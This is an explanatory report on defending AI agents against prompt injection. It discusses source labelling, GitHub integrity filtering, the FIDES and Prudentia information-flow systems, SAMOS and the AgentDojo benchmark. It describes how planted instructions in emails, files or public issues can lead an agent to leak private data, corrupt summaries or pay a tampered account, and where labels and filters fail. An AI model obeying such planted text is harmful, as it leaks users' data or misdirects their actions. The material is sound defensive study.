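The accuracy of the result depends on the labels. Suppose an assistant has two tools, one that searches the company drive and one that sends email. If someone labels the search only as "private data", U is empty and the analysis finds no leak. But Larkfield's register shows that any outside account can share a file with the product manager. If the search is also labeled "untrusted content", the analysis finds that the same two tools form a complete leak. Zhao and colleagues rarely gave a tool both labels, so an analysis based on labels like theirs could miss many such leaks.

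MCP-Scan, which Snyk now calls Agent Scan, performs this analysis. It also checks skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. According to Snyk's *Agent Scan*, the program collects tool descriptions from the MCP servers it finds, then sends them to Snyk with the tools' names for analysis. To read the descriptions, it has to start any server that runs on the user's computer, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox.

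Agent Scan still looks for toxic flows, and Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* recommends it to teams that work with agents. But a description such as "search files in the drive" doesn't show that a supplier wrote half the files. Agent Scan also supports mostly coding tools and desktop programs, and doesn't support Rovo or Microsoft 365 Copilot. An auditor can use the scan to find combinations of tools, but should first use the register to correct the labels.

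### Possible responses and their costs

Once the auditor knows which rows matter most, the company can choose among several responses:

| Response | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the source | None of its text reaches the model directly | The assistant can't answer from it |
| Narrow the source | Fewer people can write to what the assistant reads | People may send the same text another way |
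| Exclude some writers | Trusted people's text still gets through | Answers may have gaps that nobody notices |
| Use separate sessions | Strangers' text and private data stay apart | One task can't use both |
| Show the author beside each citation | The requester can judge the claim | The requester has to look |
| Require approval before actions | A person can stop a bad action | Interruptions, which people learn to click through |

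An organization can disconnect a source that nobody uses, which the auditor can identify from the logs. If people use only part of a source, the organization can narrow the assistant's access to that part. Larkfield, for example, could block files from outside accounts, but customers would probably email them instead, and the same text would arrive in the mailbox. The auditor should check where the text will go before counting the block as an improvement.

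GitHub has gone furthest in excluding text based on who wrote it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter for agents that work on code repositories. The filter sorts text by the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer (someone who runs the project) has endorsed it, rather than by suspicious wording. The highest level, "merged", covers changes that maintainers have accepted into the main code, whoever wrote them. "Approved" covers text by the project's owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" adds other contributors, and "none" lets in almost everyone. A gateway removes anything below the chosen level before it reaches the model.

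On public repositories the default setting is "approved". GitHub's example of a maintenance agent lowers this to "unapproved" so that the agent can see problems reported by outside contributors. Maintainers can also let in a single issue by giving it a chosen label or, if they turn the option on, by reacting to it with a thumbs-up or a heart. With that option on, a heart meant only to thank a stranger for a comment would also let the comment in.

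When the filter removes something, the agent gets a shorter list of results, although GitHub logs each removal. If a manager asks how many people have reported a bug, the agent may leave most of them out of its count. Lockdown mode, GitHub's simpler filter, is more open about some removals. GitHub says that a request to open a particular issue returns an error if the issue's author lacks push access.

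Separate sessions would suit Larkfield's public issues. The product manager could use one session that reads only the public repository and another that reads everything else. For a task such as comparing customers' bug reports with the private roadmap, however, the product manager would have to copy a summary from one session to the other, and that summary could contain strangers' claims and perhaps their instructions.

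Of these responses, only showing the author helps the requester judge a claim after the assistant has repeated it. For example, an answer might say that the refund limit is £5,000 and add "from the product wiki, last edited yesterday by a new starter". The application should take the author's name from the source's own records, not from the model's citations, although a record may show only who pasted the text rather than who wrote it.

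Approval works best when people see few requests and can understand them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests dialogs that highlight where untrusted data came from. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) recommends replacing raw text from outside with narrow, structured choices when a model or a person has to decide. A person can check "Pay £400 to a new account named in an email from outside?" more reliably than a long transcript.

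A company can also have software check actions before they take effect. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the principles of its agent system, which limits what agents can write and removes secrets from their output. This lets the agent read more widely, but a check for secrets won't detect a wrong figure.

Larkfield's most practical choice is probably to keep the mailbox connected and require approval for any email to an outside address. The product manager would still see approval requests for ordinary replies to customers, so the company would have to monitor whether people were reading the requests.

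### Acting only on trusted data

Software can use source labels to decide which actions need approval. Costa and colleagues, who supplied the union rule for combined texts, built an agent called FIDES that checks labels before each action. A consequential action, such as sending an email or a payment, may go ahead only if it depends on trusted data. For a tool f with inputs a₁ to aₙ, the basic rule is

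label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = trusted

where ⊔ combines labels as it does in Flowsh, and label(f) describes the data behind the decision to use the tool. Another rule allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it. A company can apply either rule or both, depending on the tool.

Under the first rule, an ordinary agent can't take any more consequential actions after it reads one email from a stranger, because its whole context is then untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the model that plans the task only the variable's name.

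Suppose the product manager asks for a summary of the last three emails and wants it sent to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planning model requests the emails, and FIDES puts them in a variable.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. FIDES puts that in a second variable.
3. The planning model tells the Slack tool to send the second variable to the colleague.

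The emails can't change who receives the summary, because the planning model chose the colleague without reading them. But an email can still spoil the summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a planted instruction makes the summary empty. A stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but then the assistant couldn't send summaries of outside mail.

For some tasks, the planner needs information from the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. Like Trident, FIDES can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no. The planner can also open the variable and read the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted.

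Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policies enforced, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the policies enforced, no attacks succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly or the policies allowed.

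That result depends on nearly perfect labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A company has to learn this from an audit. If someone wrongly labels a source as trusted, the rule won't stop an attack through it.

The rules also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, with the mean of the four environments in the last column:

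| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

When the rules were enforced, the ordinary agent completed about half as many tasks, and FIDES raised the completion rate by only about 8 percentage points on average. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks, where the rules allowed many tools to work with untrusted text and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and its average advantage grew to 16 points.

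Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule forbids when the file is untrusted.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to agents like FIDES. The ordinary agent in the first row acts without asking anyone, whereas many real products ask for approval before consequential actions. The researchers, some of whom also worked on FIDES, therefore count how many tasks an agent can finish with at most k approvals:

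share(k) = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the researchers' new agent, completed 59.1%. By this measure, labels let an assistant do more unattended, because the software needs to ask for approval only for actions that break a rule.

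Prudentia improves on FIDES by telling the planning model which rules apply to each tool and whether the model's context is still trusted. The model can then avoid opening a variable unless the task requires it. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over all completed tasks) but finished slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user gets one request instead of ten, but any planted line the user overlooks would also be trusted. The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so their figures measure how often an agent would ask, but not how well real users would answer.

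### Labels in working systems

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that the software treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, so a source that the auditor missed would be treated as safe. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would cause more unnecessary blocks but make a forgotten source much less dangerous.

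Labelling every item takes work, so the Brown University master's thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes labelling whole tools. Ntousakis's system, SAMOS, is a gateway between the assistant and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator rates the confidentiality of each tool's sources, and of the places it writes to, as high or low. SAMOS then tracks what each session has read.

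Ntousakis tested SAMOS on the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated. Reading a public issue gave the session a low label. When the planted instruction told the assistant to open a private repository, SAMOS blocked the request. The thesis reports only this one case. Labeling a whole tool is awkward here because the same GitHub tool can read both public and private repositories. Either the tool has to report which kind it has opened, or the developer has to split it in two.

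SAMOS's labels also record who may read a source, not who can write to it. This works for a public repository, which strangers can both read and write to, but not for a mailbox, which is highly confidential even though anyone can write to it. A label of "high" would be correct for the mailbox, but it wouldn't show the gateway that a stranger might have written the text.

Microsoft and GitHub take a similar shortcut. An optional setting on GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from public repositories "untrusted" and those from private repositories "trusted". Microsoft says an agent can then work without approvals in either kind of repository, but can't post publicly after reading both. This is sensible if only employees write in the private repository, but if a bot copies customers' emails into that repository's issues, the server would label strangers' words as trusted. An auditor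 who has traced what the bots copy would know to change that label.

### Would restrictions make the assistant useless?

Most of what an office worker reads comes from other people, and much of it legitimately tells the worker what to do. *AgentDyn* (2026) argues that most instructions in outside content are harmless and helpful, such as a checkout page's request that the user log in first. An assistant that never acted on such instructions would be of little use.

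The objection is strongest against disconnecting sources, because labelling them can restrict the assistant's actions while still letting it read them. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on what the agent read in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of both its banking and Slack tasks. In the other 95% of workspace tasks, an agent could in principle plan every action from the user's request and still summarise or forward what other people wrote.

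The 5% may be too low for real offices. *AgentDyn* criticises existing benchmarks for using tasks that an agent can plan fully in advance, which makes strict defences look more practical than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences became less effective as requests left more to outside content. Such requests range from those where the user gives every detail, such as a new postal address, to those where the user tells the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Restrictions will get in the way of the second kind, which also gives an outsider the most control.

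Larkfield can reduce how often the assistant needs approval by deciding which classes of writer to trust. If it trusts everything up to "whole organisation", the assistant can act freely after reading the pricing notes, the roadmap folder and the wiki, and would need approval only after reading any of the other five sources. This carries some risk from careless colleagues and stolen accounts, but the company already accepts that risk when employees act on each other's messages.

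Hiding outsiders' text can even help an agent do its tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. Prudentia completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth, because the planted text often distracted the ordinary agent. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which don't require reading what strangers have written.

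### Are filters and training enough?

Another view is that better models make labelling unnecessary. In 2025 Willison wrote that a model asked to summarise a web page had a "very good chance" of obeying a planted instruction on it. Gray Swan's tests showed that this is no longer true of the best models. For an assistant that only reads and answers, a company could reasonably rely on a good model and do little labelling. Microsoft itself advises developers to leave out FIDES when an agent has no privileged tools, because the worst outcome is then a wrong answer.

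The case for labels is stronger when one failure could do serious harm. Willison objected that a filter which catches 95% of attacks would be unacceptable in web security, because attackers can keep trying. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers got past one combination of defences every time and 12 others almost as easily. The newest models are harder to attack than the ones in that study, but a high test score doesn't guarantee that the next attack will fail.

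Labels can also catch mistakes when nobody is attacking. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also emailed Alex. Even without planted instructions, the agent might include the figures in its reply to Marco. If the figures carried a label listing who may read them, the email couldn't go out without Alex's approval.

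Training a model to resist planted instructions also does little to protect against planted facts. In one of *AutoDojo*'s example requests, the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, which supplies both the amount and the payee. If somebody has changed the account number, the file contains no suspicious instruction for the model to refuse, and paying that account is what the user asked for. A rule requiring the payee to come from a trusted source would hold the payment until someone had checked it, if the file's label showed that an outsider could have edited the file.
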